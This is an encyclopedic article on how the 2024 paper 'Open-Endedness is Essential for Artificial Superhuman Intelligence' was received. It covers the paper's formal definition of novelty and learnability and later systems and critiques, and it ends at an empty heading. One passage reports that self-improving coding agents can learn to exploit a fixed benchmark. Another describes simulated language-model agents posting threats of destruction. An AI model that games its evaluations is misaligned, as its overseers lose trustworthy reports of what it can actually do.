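# Reception and critique of "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence"

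## What the 2024 paper argued

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argued that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. An open-ended process keeps producing new and interesting things. Biological evolution is the standard example, and human culture and technology are others. The term became prominent in the 1990s in artificial life, a field whose researchers tried to measure evolution's perpetual novelty and reproduce it on computers. The paper applied the idea to advanced AI and offered a formal definition of open-endedness.

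"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" is a position paper, which defends a view instead of reporting an experiment. Its eight authors all worked at Google DeepMind. Edward Hughes and Michael Dennis were equal first authors, and the other six were Feryal Behbahani, Aditi Mavalankar, Jack Parker-Holder, Tim Rocktäschel, Tom Schaul and Yuge Shi. They published it in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, with the word "Position" added to the start of the title. The conference programme included a fifteen-minute talk on the paper on 25 July 2024, in a session on agents and world modelling.

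Most of the group had worked together before. dblp's *Feryal M. P. Behbahani* lists Behbahani, Hughes, Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel as co-authors of the 2023 paper on AdA, an agent that adapts to unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world about as fast as people do. Seven of the eight, all but Schaul, also co-wrote Genie (2024), which presented a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. TWIML AI's undated profile, *Tim Rocktäschel*, lists Rocktäschel as lead of DeepMind's Open-Endedness Team. Parker-Holder has since left DeepMind. Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, reported that Parker-Holder and two former colleagues founded the start-up Emulate in August 2026. Behbahani appears to have made no public comment of her own on the paper, and her present post is unclear.

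### The definition

In 2023, Olivier Sigaud and colleagues defined a process as open-ended if an observer always eventually encounters something in it that is new from the observer's perspective. Hughes and colleagues kept the observer but set out to define "new" more precisely. Under their definition, a system is open-ended to an observer exactly when that observer finds its successive artifacts both novel and learnable. An artifact can be anything the observer can examine, such as a game strategy, an aircraft design, a proof or a trained agent.

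The formal version starts with a system that produces a sequence of artifacts. After seeing the first t artifacts, an observer has a statistical model that predicts later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly that model predicts the artifact at a later time T, so a larger loss means a more surprising artifact. Because artifacts may be partly random, the conditions use the expected loss, E[ℓ(t, T)], which is roughly the average loss over many identical copies of the system.

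The condition for novelty is

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists". Stop the observer's learning at any moment t. Choose any artifact T that comes after that moment. Somewhere beyond T there must be another artifact, T′, that the frozen model predicts worse. The very next artifact need not be harder, and easy ones may come in between, as long as a harder one always turns up eventually.

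The condition for learnability is

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here the target is fixed and the observer's history grows. For every artifact T and every pair of earlier times t < t′, an observer who has watched until t′ must predict T better than one who stopped at t. Hughes and colleagues concede that this is rather strict, and they suggest a more practical version in which the prediction loss may sometimes fail to fall, provided that the probability of this stays below a small number δ.

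As an invented example of how the conditions fit together, suppose the expected loss is the number of steps between the last artifact seen and the one to predict.

| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 | Loss on artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Novelty means that the loss rises along each row, so an observer who has stopped learning finds later artifacts increasingly hard to predict. Learnability means that the loss falls from top to bottom of each column, as more experience makes the same artifact easier to predict.

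Hughes and colleagues use two imaginary television sets to show why neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone. The first set shows uniform random noise. An observer can keep improving its model of the noise's statistics, so the set is learnable. But once the model matches the true distribution, no later frame is harder to predict than any other. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance and no amount of learning removes it. Taking the expectation averages it out, so the set is not novel.

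The second set also shows noise, but every so often a remote control switches it to a new, arbitrary distribution. Each change of channel can surprise the observer, so there is novelty. Learnability fails because watching the earlier channels does not help the observer predict the next one. A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial, error and reward. Agents rewarded only for novelty can get stuck in front of a source of random noise because it remains unpredictable.

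Some random processes pass the test. One example, which is not from the paper, is the running total of a series of coin tosses, with plus one for heads and minus one for tails. An observer who predicts this total and measures loss by squared error gets the same figures as those in the table. The process satisfies both conditions as written, though few people would call it inventive.

In the formal definition, the observer's choice of loss takes the place of the word "interesting", because the loss determines which features of an artifact the observer tries to predict. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. The student may ignore the choice of font and study a new method closely. Earlier papers make the current one easier to predict, while work far enough ahead stays surprising, as quantum mechanics would be to someone who knew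 only Newtonian physics. The observer must fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent a more interesting series and credit the system with it.

An appendix restates the definition in terms of data compression. A sequence of artifacts is novel if an observer with a fixed history needs ever longer descriptions to encode later artifacts, and learnable if a longer history shortens the description of any given artifact. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that this version is equivalent to the original under suitable conditions, but do not prove it.

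### Observers and time horizons

The same system can be open-ended to one observer and not to another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended to a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs novel and can learn from them. It is not open-ended to a mouse, which might find the designs novel but could never grasp the principles behind them, or to a superintelligent alien, which understands the designs but knows too much about the subject to be surprised by them.

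"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" treats humans as the most important observers for AI research, because the aim is to produce artifacts of value to people. Its definition nevertheless allows observers of any kind, so it also covers biological evolution, which is not directed at a human audience, and systems whose abilities exceed those of humans. A system can even observe itself, as when a program plays against its own latest strategy and learns from the result. When this feedback is used to improve the system, the paper uses the term "proxy observer", meaning a stand-in for the external observer.

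Any actual observer watches for a limited period, the time horizon, which Hughes and colleagues write as τ. A system is *finitely* open-ended with time horizon τ if it meets both conditions for artifacts within that period, and *infinitely* open-ended if it continues to meet them however long the period becomes. A system can therefore count as open-ended for an afternoon or a century, whether or not it remains so afterwards.

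An observer's memory can also limit open-endedness. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order of difficulty will keep meeting new material, and earlier articles will help with later ones. But eventually the reader will begin to forget. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, so a longer reading history stops helping and learnability breaks down. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an ASI with a larger memory might judge itself open-ended long after humans had stopped finding it so.

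### Which existing systems qualify

Hughes and colleagues then applied the definition to existing AI systems, with a human as the observer, starting with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The artifacts are the successive policies, or rules for choosing moves, that AlphaGo produces during training. These were novel to experts because they included winning moves that a professional would hardly ever play. They were also learnable, because people who studied AlphaGo's play improved their own results against it, though further training still yielded policies that beat these people. AlphaGo therefore counts as open-ended, but it is narrow, since self-play within the rules of one game cannot by itself produce science or technology that draws on several fields.

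Whether a Go-playing system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. An oracle who already knew the perfect strategy would never find a new policy novel. An average player would find the system's policies novel earlier in its training than an expert would, but would eventually be unable to use them to improve their own play.

AdA handles a wider range of tasks. Its world, XLand2, offers 25 billion task variants, and training favours those from which the agent can learn most. The artifacts are saved copies of the agent from successive stages of training, and the observer tries to predict what each will be able to do. New abilities keep appearing in an order that a person can follow, but after about one month of training the novelty begins to level off, because the richness of the task space and the size of the agent's neural network are limited. Hughes and colleagues therefore class AdA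 as finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about one month. They add that with ten times the computing power it would almost certainly no longer be open-ended, unless the environment and the agent grew as well.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" finds a similar limit in POET, a system that evolves a population of obstacle courses together with the agents that try to cross them. Agents move from one course to another, which lets them solve courses that they could not solve by training directly on the final challenge. Each mutation is small, so a course's ancestry helps predict its features. But the courses can vary only within parameters fixed by the designers, and once the agents can cross every possible terrain, the system stops producing novelty.

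The paper's negative example is foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, that learn from broad data and can serve many tasks. The reasoning is the same as for the first television. A foundation model typically learns from a fixed dataset, whose distribution must be learnable because the model learned it. An observer who can model the same data will therefore eventually run out of things to learn from the model's output, which then stops being novel. This conclusion applies only to observers who can model the training data, so a model that covers enough subjects may look open-ended for a long time to a person with an ordinary memory.

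Hughes and colleagues raise two complications themselves. Developers periodically retrain foundation models on new data, including data from the models' own interactions with people, so the dataset is not truly fixed. A model's output also depends on its context, the text it receives as input, which could in principle let it recombine ideas endlessly if something outside the model checked the results. They treat both as opportunities for the programme they go on to recommend.

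### The argument

The case for necessity is spread over the introduction and the third section of the paper. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. An ASI, by definition, outperforms humans across a wide range of tasks.
2. Humans, as individuals and as societies, gain new knowledge and technology by open-ended invention.
3. So an ASI must be open-ended.
4. Training on data that people have collected in advance is unlikely to produce open-endedness.
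5. So the way to ASI is to combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms.

The paper states steps 2 and 3 in two consecutive sentences of the introduction and defends step 4 at greater length. Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to be able to assemble a sufficient dataset efficiently in advance. They do not claim such a dataset is impossible, since any ASI will have consumed a finite amount of data by the time it exists. They write that open-endedness is "fundamentally an *experiential* process", because to keep surprising and teaching an observer, a system has to adapt to what it has already produced and to what the observer has come to believe. A static dataset could teach this only if it recorded how discoveries come about, and people seldom write down the development of ideas and inventions neatly or completely. They also cite forecasts that high-quality text and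 images for training may soon run out, and they expected in 2024 that gains from scaling up on passive data alone would soon level off.

Hughes and colleagues model their alternative on the scientific method, in which people form hypotheses, test them against evidence and build on what survives. Such a system would gather its own data as it went along. Step 5 is partly a claim about speed, since they call this approach the fastest path to ASI, whereas step 3 is a claim about every ASI, however it is built.

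The paper proposed combining foundation models with open-ended algorithms because each supplies something the other lacks. Open-endedness research had long struggled because the space of possible artifacts is enormous and most of them interest no one. A foundation model trained on human writing and images can roughly predict what people will find interesting. It can also produce sensible variations on an existing idea, a role similar to that of mutation in evolution. The open-ended algorithm supplies the continuing search.

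Hughes and colleagues sketch four overlapping routes to such a combination:

- **Reinforcement learning:** an agent acts so as to shape its own stream of experience, with a foundation model as proxy observer to steer its exploration towards things that people would find novel and worth learning.
- **Self-improvement:** a model uses tools, simulations and its own criticism to generate new knowledge, judge its performance and adapt its further learning.
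- **Task generation:** a second process keeps setting problems at the edge of an agent's ability, drawing on the internet or on a world model such as Genie for an almost unlimited supply.
- **Evolutionary algorithms:** a language model varies prompts or programs and helps to select the best, as in DeepMind's FunSearch, which evolved programs that yielded new results in mathematics.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" suggested that open-ended AI systems might be only a few steps away, and devoted a full section to their safety risks. Early press coverage mostly relayed the argument. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the definition, the examples and the four routes, emphasised that ever-larger datasets would not be enough for ASI, and remarked that Google's own Gemini model did not yet offer breakthroughs of this kind.

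## How later research has used and disputed its definition

Researchers have cited "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" for its thesis, adopted its definition for their own systems, and rejected that definition as incomplete. In *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) examined how open-endedness relates to creativity, which the neighbouring field of computational creativity tries to reproduce in machines. Their introduction cited the claim about superhuman AI to show why open-endedness matters, but they did not test it. They also complained that definitions of open-endedness, including the one in "Open-Endedness is Essential", often mix in creativity without saying how the two differ.

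The standard definition of creativity, which Soros and colleagues take from psychology, requires a product to be both novel and valuable. Hughes and colleagues instead require novelty and learnability, so value counts only if the observer's loss happens to reflect it. They designed their definition partly to formalise Soros's remark that an open-ended system surprises people in ways that make sense afterwards. But something can make sense afterwards and still be useless, which is the basis of the most direct challenge to the definition.

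### An application to teamwork

In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) adopted the definition and argued that their system satisfies it. ROTATE trains an AI agent to cooperate with partners it has never met. In each of many rounds, a generator creates a teammate with whom the current agent does badly, and the agent then practises with that teammate and all the earlier ones.

The generator searches for teammates that cause high *cooperative regret*, the score a teammate would achieve with its ideal partner minus its score with the agent. Rewarding regret alone could produce teammates that sabotage the game, so ROTATE also rewards the generator for teammates that some partner could work with well.

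Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE on an apple-gathering game and five kitchen layouts from the video game Overcooked, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates for each task. Compared with six other methods, it had the highest average score on five of the six tasks. The exception was a kitchen in which each agent can cook without the other's help.

Wang and colleagues apply the 2024 definition by treating the learning agent as the observer, the generated teammates as the artifacts and cooperative regret as the loss. They argue that novelty holds "by construction", because the generator builds each new teammate to increase the agent's regret.

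That argument does not show that ROTATE meets the formal condition, which requires later teammates to be ever harder for a fixed version of the agent. ROTATE instead generates each new teammate to challenge the latest version. A teammate that exposes a weakness in the tenth version may not be difficult for the fifth. And if the generator had already found the teammate that causes the fifth version the most regret possible, no later teammate could cause it more, so the novelty condition would not be met.

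Wang and colleagues plot the regret that each new teammate causes the current agent, and in most tasks the peak regret falls over successive rounds. This decline does not support novelty, but it does not refute it either, because the agent keeps learning. A direct test would be to save a copy of the agent and pair it with every later teammate.

As evidence of learnability, the ROTATE paper reports that the agent's scores with unfamiliar test teammates rise over training. For any given teammate, a higher score means lower regret. This evidence is indirect because the definition concerns a system's own later artifacts, and ROTATE did not generate the test teammates. The curves also show averages, while the strict condition requires improvement on every artifact. ROTATE's case for open-endedness therefore combines an argument for novelty with a proxy measurement for learnability, though its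 success at teamwork does not depend on either.

### Systems that use other criteria

Two systems from 2026 are designed for continual innovation but assess it differently. *TerraLingua*, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world of agents run by language models. The agents live on a grid, need food to survive, and die when their energy or allotted lifespan runs out. Their ten kinds of action include moving, giving or stealing energy, reproducing, and writing or editing texts that remain in the world after the agents that wrote them die. The language models do not learn during a run, so lasting change has to build up in these texts.

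Late in one run, between steps 2,603 and 2,790, agents posted orders to report to a command hub, then manifestos for independence, then a new order that threatened unauthorised collaborators with destruction. In another example, notes about first meetings grew into a formal protocol for sharing energy and a detailed master plan. A separate language model, the "AI Anthropologist", reads the records afterwards and classifies the behaviour of individuals and groups and the role of texts. It found cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government and branching families of texts. It also infers which texts descend from which, so the evidence for accumulating culture depends partly on its judgement.

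*TerraLingua* defines open-endedness as sustained production of novel structures that retain and elaborate earlier innovations. This differs from the learnability that Hughes and colleagues require, because earlier texts might help an observer predict later ones even if no agent had built on them. Hughes and colleagues suggested using language models to judge novelty and learnability. *TerraLingua*'s Anthropologist is also an outside observer, but it interprets a finished history and does not have to forecast the next artifact.

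*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the systems that produce its own later versions. It follows the Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, in which coding agents edit their own code and a fixed benchmark ranks the resulting variants. Zhang and colleagues describe this as open-ended evolution in their paper's subtitle. Iacob and colleagues object that a fixed benchmark loses its value once agents reach the top score or learn to exploit it, and that some tasks, such as writing scientific papers, have no benchmark.

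The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore evolves the evaluators along with the agents. It divides the search into periods. In each one, a fixed evaluator grades every agent while rival evaluators compete on a separate set of examples with known answers. A rival that does better than the current evaluator replaces it for the next period, and the system deletes the scores that depended on the old one.

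Iacob and colleagues compared the coding agent this produced with one from a similar search whose evaluator never changed. They tested both agents on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, and ran both on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the percentage of unseen tasks each agent solved at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra alone | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluators |
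|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Medium | 76.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| High | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.7 |

A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best writer found with evolving evaluators, compared with 21.8% from the fixed-evaluator search. The Red Queen system had evolved one of those reviewers, but without that reviewer the acceptance rates were still about 44% and 26%. No humans reviewed the papers. The results for mathematical proofs are weaker. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people, but its lead disappeared when Iacob and colleagues left their own evolved grader off the panel.

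Iacob and colleagues measure success by performance on tasks, not by novelty and learnability. Their Red Queen evaluators grade artifacts and can be replaced by ones with stricter standards, whereas the observer in the 2024 definition predicts artifacts and keeps the same loss throughout.

### Whether observers would agree

An invented example shows how much the 2024 definition can depend on the observer. A counter outputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. One observer always predicts that future outputs will equal the last number it saw, and its loss is the size of the error. After 10 outputs, the error is 5 for the 15th output and 10 for the 20th, so later outputs are harder to predict. After 12 outputs, the error for the 15th falls to 3, so seeing more outputs improves the prediction. The same pattern holds throughout the sequence, which makes the counter open-ended to this observer. Another observer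 notices the rule and extrapolates it, so it soon makes no errors and finds nothing novel.

The definition allows a naive observer, who chooses a loss in advance and updates the prediction after every output. Some artificial-life researchers had already argued that judgements of open-endedness cannot be objective. Hughes and colleagues reply that whether a system is open-ended becomes an objective question once someone specifies the observer. If the observers are human, for example, researchers can measure how well people predict the system's artifacts.

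Hughes and colleagues also suggest that reasonable observers might eventually agree about which systems are open-ended. They model a reasonable observer using Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. Observers whose predictions eventually come close to this ideal would come to agree, but they say it remains an open question whether all reasonable observers would.

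Convergence would solve the problem of the counter, because "add one each time" is a very simple explanation, but other difficulties would remain. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and agreement in the long run may come too late for an observer with a limited time horizon. Observers who make the same predictions can still disagree if they use different losses. Agreement would not guarantee a sensible verdict either, since ideal observers who used squared error would all call the running total of coin tosses described earlier open-ended.

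### Whether novelty and learnability bring improvement

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that the 2024 definition is insufficient because an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without gaining any information that helps it perform better.

Their alternative applies to *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that may vary by chance. An unknown quantity, θ, determines how much each action pays on average, and the agent learns about θ from the rewards it receives. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is the minimum amount of information about θ that the agent's choice must reflect for the expected reward to reach ρ:

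B(ρ) = inf { I(θ; A) : E[r(θ, A)] ≥ ρ }

Here A is the chosen action, r(θ, A) is its average reward for a given θ, and inf means the lowest value that qualifying ways of choosing A can reach or approach. I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and A, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It is zero if A is chosen without any information about θ. Zhu and Van Roy measure information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow at least in proportion to time. In such an environment, an agent can keep acquiring useful information at a steady rate.

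With a limited set of actions this is impossible. Picking out one action from 1,000 takes at most log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, roughly the information in ten yes-or-no answers. The bit-equivalent therefore can't exceed 6.9 nats, however long the agent plays and however large the rewards. The agent may still learn much more than it can use. If an action always gives the same reward between 0 and 1, trying it once reveals a number with endless decimal places, but most of those digits don't help the agent choose.

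An infinite supply of actions is not enough for open-endedness either. Zhu and Van Roy prove that if the actions' average payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, the average bit-equivalent after T steps is at most log T, which grows far too slowly to qualify.

The environment they prove open-ended is the "insatiable linear bandit". It works like an endless row of switches, and the agent can turn on any finite number of them at once. Each switch changes the reward by a fixed but unknown amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Only about 16% of switches help, so turning on unfamiliar ones usually lowers the reward. The agent must keep identifying good switches to raise its expected reward, and it never runs out of new ones to investigate.

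Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems, fails here. It draws a plausible value for every switch and then picks the action that would be best if those values were correct. Since infinitely many untested switches will look good in any such draw, no finite choice is best. Restricting the agent to the first M switches makes the problem manageable but caps the bit-equivalent at M log 2. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can succeed by considering more switches as it learns, but they acknowledge a limitation: the agent's designer must supply a suitable schedule for doing so.

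Zhu and Van Roy also acknowledge that their definition covers only bandit problems, in which the agent's actions do not change the situation it faces next. It therefore cannot yet classify AlphaGo, AdA or POET. Their definition also classifies environments, by whether some agent could keep gaining useful information in them, whereas Hughes and colleagues classify systems, by whether their artifacts are novel and learnable to a particular observer. An agent can get stuck in an environment that is open-ended by Zhu and Van Roy's definition, as the agent restricted to M switches does.

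The new definition still depends on what someone knows. θ is random because it represents the designer's uncertainty before the agent starts. If the designer already knew θ, no choice could reveal anything more about it, and every achievable reward would have a bit-equivalent of zero. The Go oracle in the 2024 paper is similar to a designer who already knows θ.

Another invented example supports the objection about performance. Suppose a system produces a series of game strategies, and a coin toss decides whether each scores one point more than the last or three points fewer. The scores fall by one point per step on average. An observer who knows this and tries to minimize squared error still predicts distant scores less accurately than near ones, and predicts better with a longer history. The series therefore satisfies both conditions of the 2024 definition even though the strategies get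 worse.

A different loss could rule this out. ROTATE's loss is the agent's shortfall from the best possible teamwork, so learnability under that loss means that the agent itself plays better with each given teammate as it gains experience. This answers the objection for ROTATE if the condition holds, although a shrinking shortfall would not show how much information the improvement required, which is what the bit-equivalent measures. The objection still applies to the general definition, which allows losses unrelated to performance, but a definition meant to include biological evolution cannot easily assume that there is a score to improve.

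*TerraLingua* reports an older objection from artificial life research that also applies to the choice of loss. Most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to decide in advance what to examine and along which dimensions, but an open-ended system may innovate in ways that nobody foresaw. For example, an observer who judges aircraft only by speed and range would miss the invention of a silent one, and could not add noise to the list later because the 2024 definition fixes the loss in advance. A loss that covered every detail of an artifact would miss less but would give weight to trivia. *TerraLingua*'s Anthropologist can describe surprises in ordinary language, but it too relies on behavioural labels and rating scales that the researchers fixed after some exploratory runs.

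## Whether superhuman AI has to be open-ended

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" (2024) claims that any ASI must be open-ended and that open-ended algorithms are the way to build one. Either claim could be true without the other. An open-ended system might emerge from ordinary training, and open-ended search might be the quickest way to build a system that does not stay open-ended.

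### What superhuman performance requires

People gain knowledge through open-ended invention, but it does not follow that a system that outperforms them must do the same. The most natural reply is that invention is itself one of the tasks at which an ASI must excel. However, the 2024 paper defines ASI by comparison with any individual human, and much human invention is the work of societies over generations. A system could do better research than every living scientist without matching what science achieves in a century.

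*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for ASI, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and must do it perhaps ten times faster. Such a system would have to make discoveries. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, as the 2024 authors did.

The novelty condition requires that a more surprising artifact always follows, but an ASI would not have to keep producing surprising artifacts forever. One that solved every problem people gave it for ten years and then ran out of surprises, as AdA began to after a month, would still have been superhuman for those ten years. This is a difficulty for the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended, though it is not taken from a published critique.

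AIXI, an idealised agent that Genewein and colleagues use as the upper limit of machine intelligence, does not need to produce endless novelty to be maximally intelligent by the Legg–Hutter measure. This measure averages performance over all computable tasks and gives simple tasks more weight, and no agent scores higher than AIXI. AIXI predicts its surroundings by Solomonoff induction, described earlier, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase its reward, so it stops once it is sure enough of its environment. No computer can run AIXI, however, and in a rich enough world it might explore for a very long time.

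A more modest claim survives the objection. To do a decade of research, an ASI probably has to stay open-ended, to some observer, for about a decade. This is finite open-endedness in the 2024 paper's terms.

### The limit set by human understanding

Another difficulty, also not from a published critique, is the choice of observer. Hughes and colleagues conclude that progress towards ASI requires systems whose artifacts are novel and learnable "for a human observer". They also accept that a system whose artifacts become too complex for people to follow "would no longer be open-ended for human observers". Suppose a system designs drugs that work and machines that run, but studying its past designs never helps people anticipate the next. If it does this across a wide range of tasks, it is an ASI by their definition but is not open-ended to people.

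The claim can be defended by allowing other observers, but this makes it much weaker. An ASI might be open-ended to itself or to another AI, but even a program that counts 1, 2, 3 is open-ended to an observer who is naive enough. The claim therefore has to be restricted to observers who are too capable to find the counting program novel but can still be surprised by an ASI. Solomonoff induction, the 2024 paper's model of a reasonable observer, may be too capable, since it would eventually predict the output of any deterministic program that runs without outside input almost perfectly, however intelligent the program was.

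Hughes and colleagues also treat learnability as a design goal, writing that any open-ended system worth building should be able to bring human observers along with it. That is a reason to prefer learnable ASI, but it does not show that every ASI must be learnable.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A computer-checked proof that taught nobody anything would be an example of superhuman performance without learnability for humans.

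There is some evidence that people can learn from AI's proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so some specialists evidently learned enough from the result to improve on it. A direct test of the 2024 definition would be to check whether mathematicians who had studied a model's earlier proofs could better predict its later ones.

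### Intelligence as search

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, cite *From AGI to ASI* as recent work that sharpens the case that superhuman AI must be open-ended. They say it treats intelligence as search and equates superintelligence with "super-creativity". The report has been revised since June 2026, and its current version makes more cautious claims.

Genewein and colleagues argue that if prediction is a search through possible explanations and planning is a search through possible courses of action, then a suitable open-ended search would keep improving with more computing power. This would make open-ended search sufficient for ASI, given enough computation, without making it necessary.

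They add that brute-force search soon requires too much computation to be practical. Practical systems rely on built-in assumptions that narrow the search but can also limit what the system finds. Further progress therefore usually needs new ideas as well as more computation. They also describe a route to ASI in which no single system exceeds human ability, but millions of human-level AIs, working fast and in close coordination, might together outperform any human organisation.

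Genewein and colleagues ask whether superintelligence is super-creative, but do not claim that it is. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing conceptual space, and creating a new one. They place AI's achievements so far mostly in the first two, and suggest that creating new conceptual spaces "may be the hallmark requirement of ASI".

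One of Genewein's co-authors, Alexander Lerchner, proposed a reason current methods might fall short, which the group calls the abstraction barrier. A model trained on human writing inherits human concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues doubt, for example, that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only pre-Newtonian science, could arrive at general relativity. If the barrier is real, it supports the 2024 paper's claim that data collected in advance will not be enough. They leave open whether it is real, and note that large groups of AIs might exceed human abilities even if it limits each member.

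### What self-training can reach

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, offer a mathematical result about a common kind of self-training. A generator proposes candidates, a verifier accepts some of them, and the system stores these and retrains the generator on them. Let Q₀ be the generator's initial probability distribution and supp(Q₀), its support, be everything it has any chance of producing. Let K be the set of valid discoveries and K∞ the ones that the loop ever makes. If retraining never adds anything to the support, then

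K∞ ⊆ supp(Q₀) ∩ K

The system can discover only those valid things that it could already have produced at the start, because each round's generator can produce only outputs that the previous round's generator could.

Taken literally, the theorem rules out little for a language model, because the model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability. Avestimehr and colleagues therefore turn to *effective* support, meaning what the model has a realistic chance of producing with the computing power available. But retraining can enlarge effective support, because rewarding small successes makes better results more likely in later rounds. AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules of Go, trained by playing itself, and then won all 100 games against the earlier AlphaGo. How much the theorem limits real models therefore depends on how far retraining can enlarge their effective support, which is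 an empirical question.

Retraining can also narrow a search. If it keeps favouring an accepted artifact over an undiscovered one, the undiscovered one's relative probability shrinks exponentially, and the system may never find something it could once have produced. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that pulling each new generator back towards a fixed, broader distribution prevents this, though it does not extend the support (the set of artifacts the system can produce). To extend it, they suggest mutation, recombination, wider exploration or human guidance. Most of these are standard tools of open-ended algorithms, so the result favours the route Hughes and colleagues recommend, but it does not show that an ASI would need discoveries from outside its initial support.

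Verification becomes harder as a search succeeds. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a new, valid discovery and half of all candidates are invalid. The verifier accepts every valid candidate and wrongly accepts one invalid candidate in 1,000. About a third of what the system adds to its store is then false. Once the system has found the easy discoveries and only one candidate in 100,000 is new and valid, the false share rises to 98%, even though the verifier is as accurate as before. A formal proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts no invalid proofs of the stated theorem.

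Avestimehr and colleagues also show that if the chance of generating each valid artifact falls off as a power law with exponent α, the number of attempts needed to make D discoveries grows in proportion to D^α. With α = 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as many attempts. They caution that this result depends on the power law, and that their model leaves out changes in the concepts themselves because it treats discoveries as separate items.

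### Inventing concepts and judging them

Cao and Yang discuss those conceptual changes and argue that current AI searches within frames that people supply. They use *vocabulary gap* for the difficulty of inventing and keeping new concepts, as people did with "number", "entropy" and "gene". The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping. Sometimes the standard is clear but the test is slow, as in a drug trial. In harder cases, the concept's value lies in questions that nobody can yet express, so no existing standard can measure it.

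Cao and Yang give a formal test for whether a new concept is useful. Adding it must shorten the total description of the solutions to a family of tasks, even after counting the length of the concept's own description, and it must make some tasks solvable that previously could not be solved within a given search budget. As written, the first condition adds little to the second, because they give an unsolvable task an infinite description length. The total is therefore already infinite before the concept is added, and any finite total afterwards counts as a saving. They acknowledge that their framework is mainly conceptual and needs sharper definitions and controlled experiments.

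They rank systems by how much of the frame each can change.

| Level | What the system does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Answers within a fixed frame, without a loop of testing and improvement | Standard chat assistants |
| L1 | Improves its candidates in a loop, using a fixed verifier | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| L2 | Forms some reusable abstractions, or searches across research ideas, but people supply the standards | DreamCoder, AI co-scientists |
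| L3 | Invents concepts and revises the standards for judging them | None yet |

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose and refine programs, has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the design of computer chips. Cao and Yang regard these discoveries as real but put the system at L1 because people provide the problem, the programming language and the measure of success. They say the field has generally not made progress on the verifier gap, though they describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its evaluators, as a partial exception.

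Cao and Yang's standard is stricter than the 2024 definition. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, although it never changes the rules of Go or what counts as winning, whereas Cao and Yang place its successor AlphaZero among the systems with fixed frames. Cao and Yang also base their argument that ASI must be open-ended partly on their view of intelligence, since they find it hard to call a system generally intelligent if it cannot innovate on its own. Someone who defines ASI by performance alone could reject that premise.

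### The mathematical results of 2026

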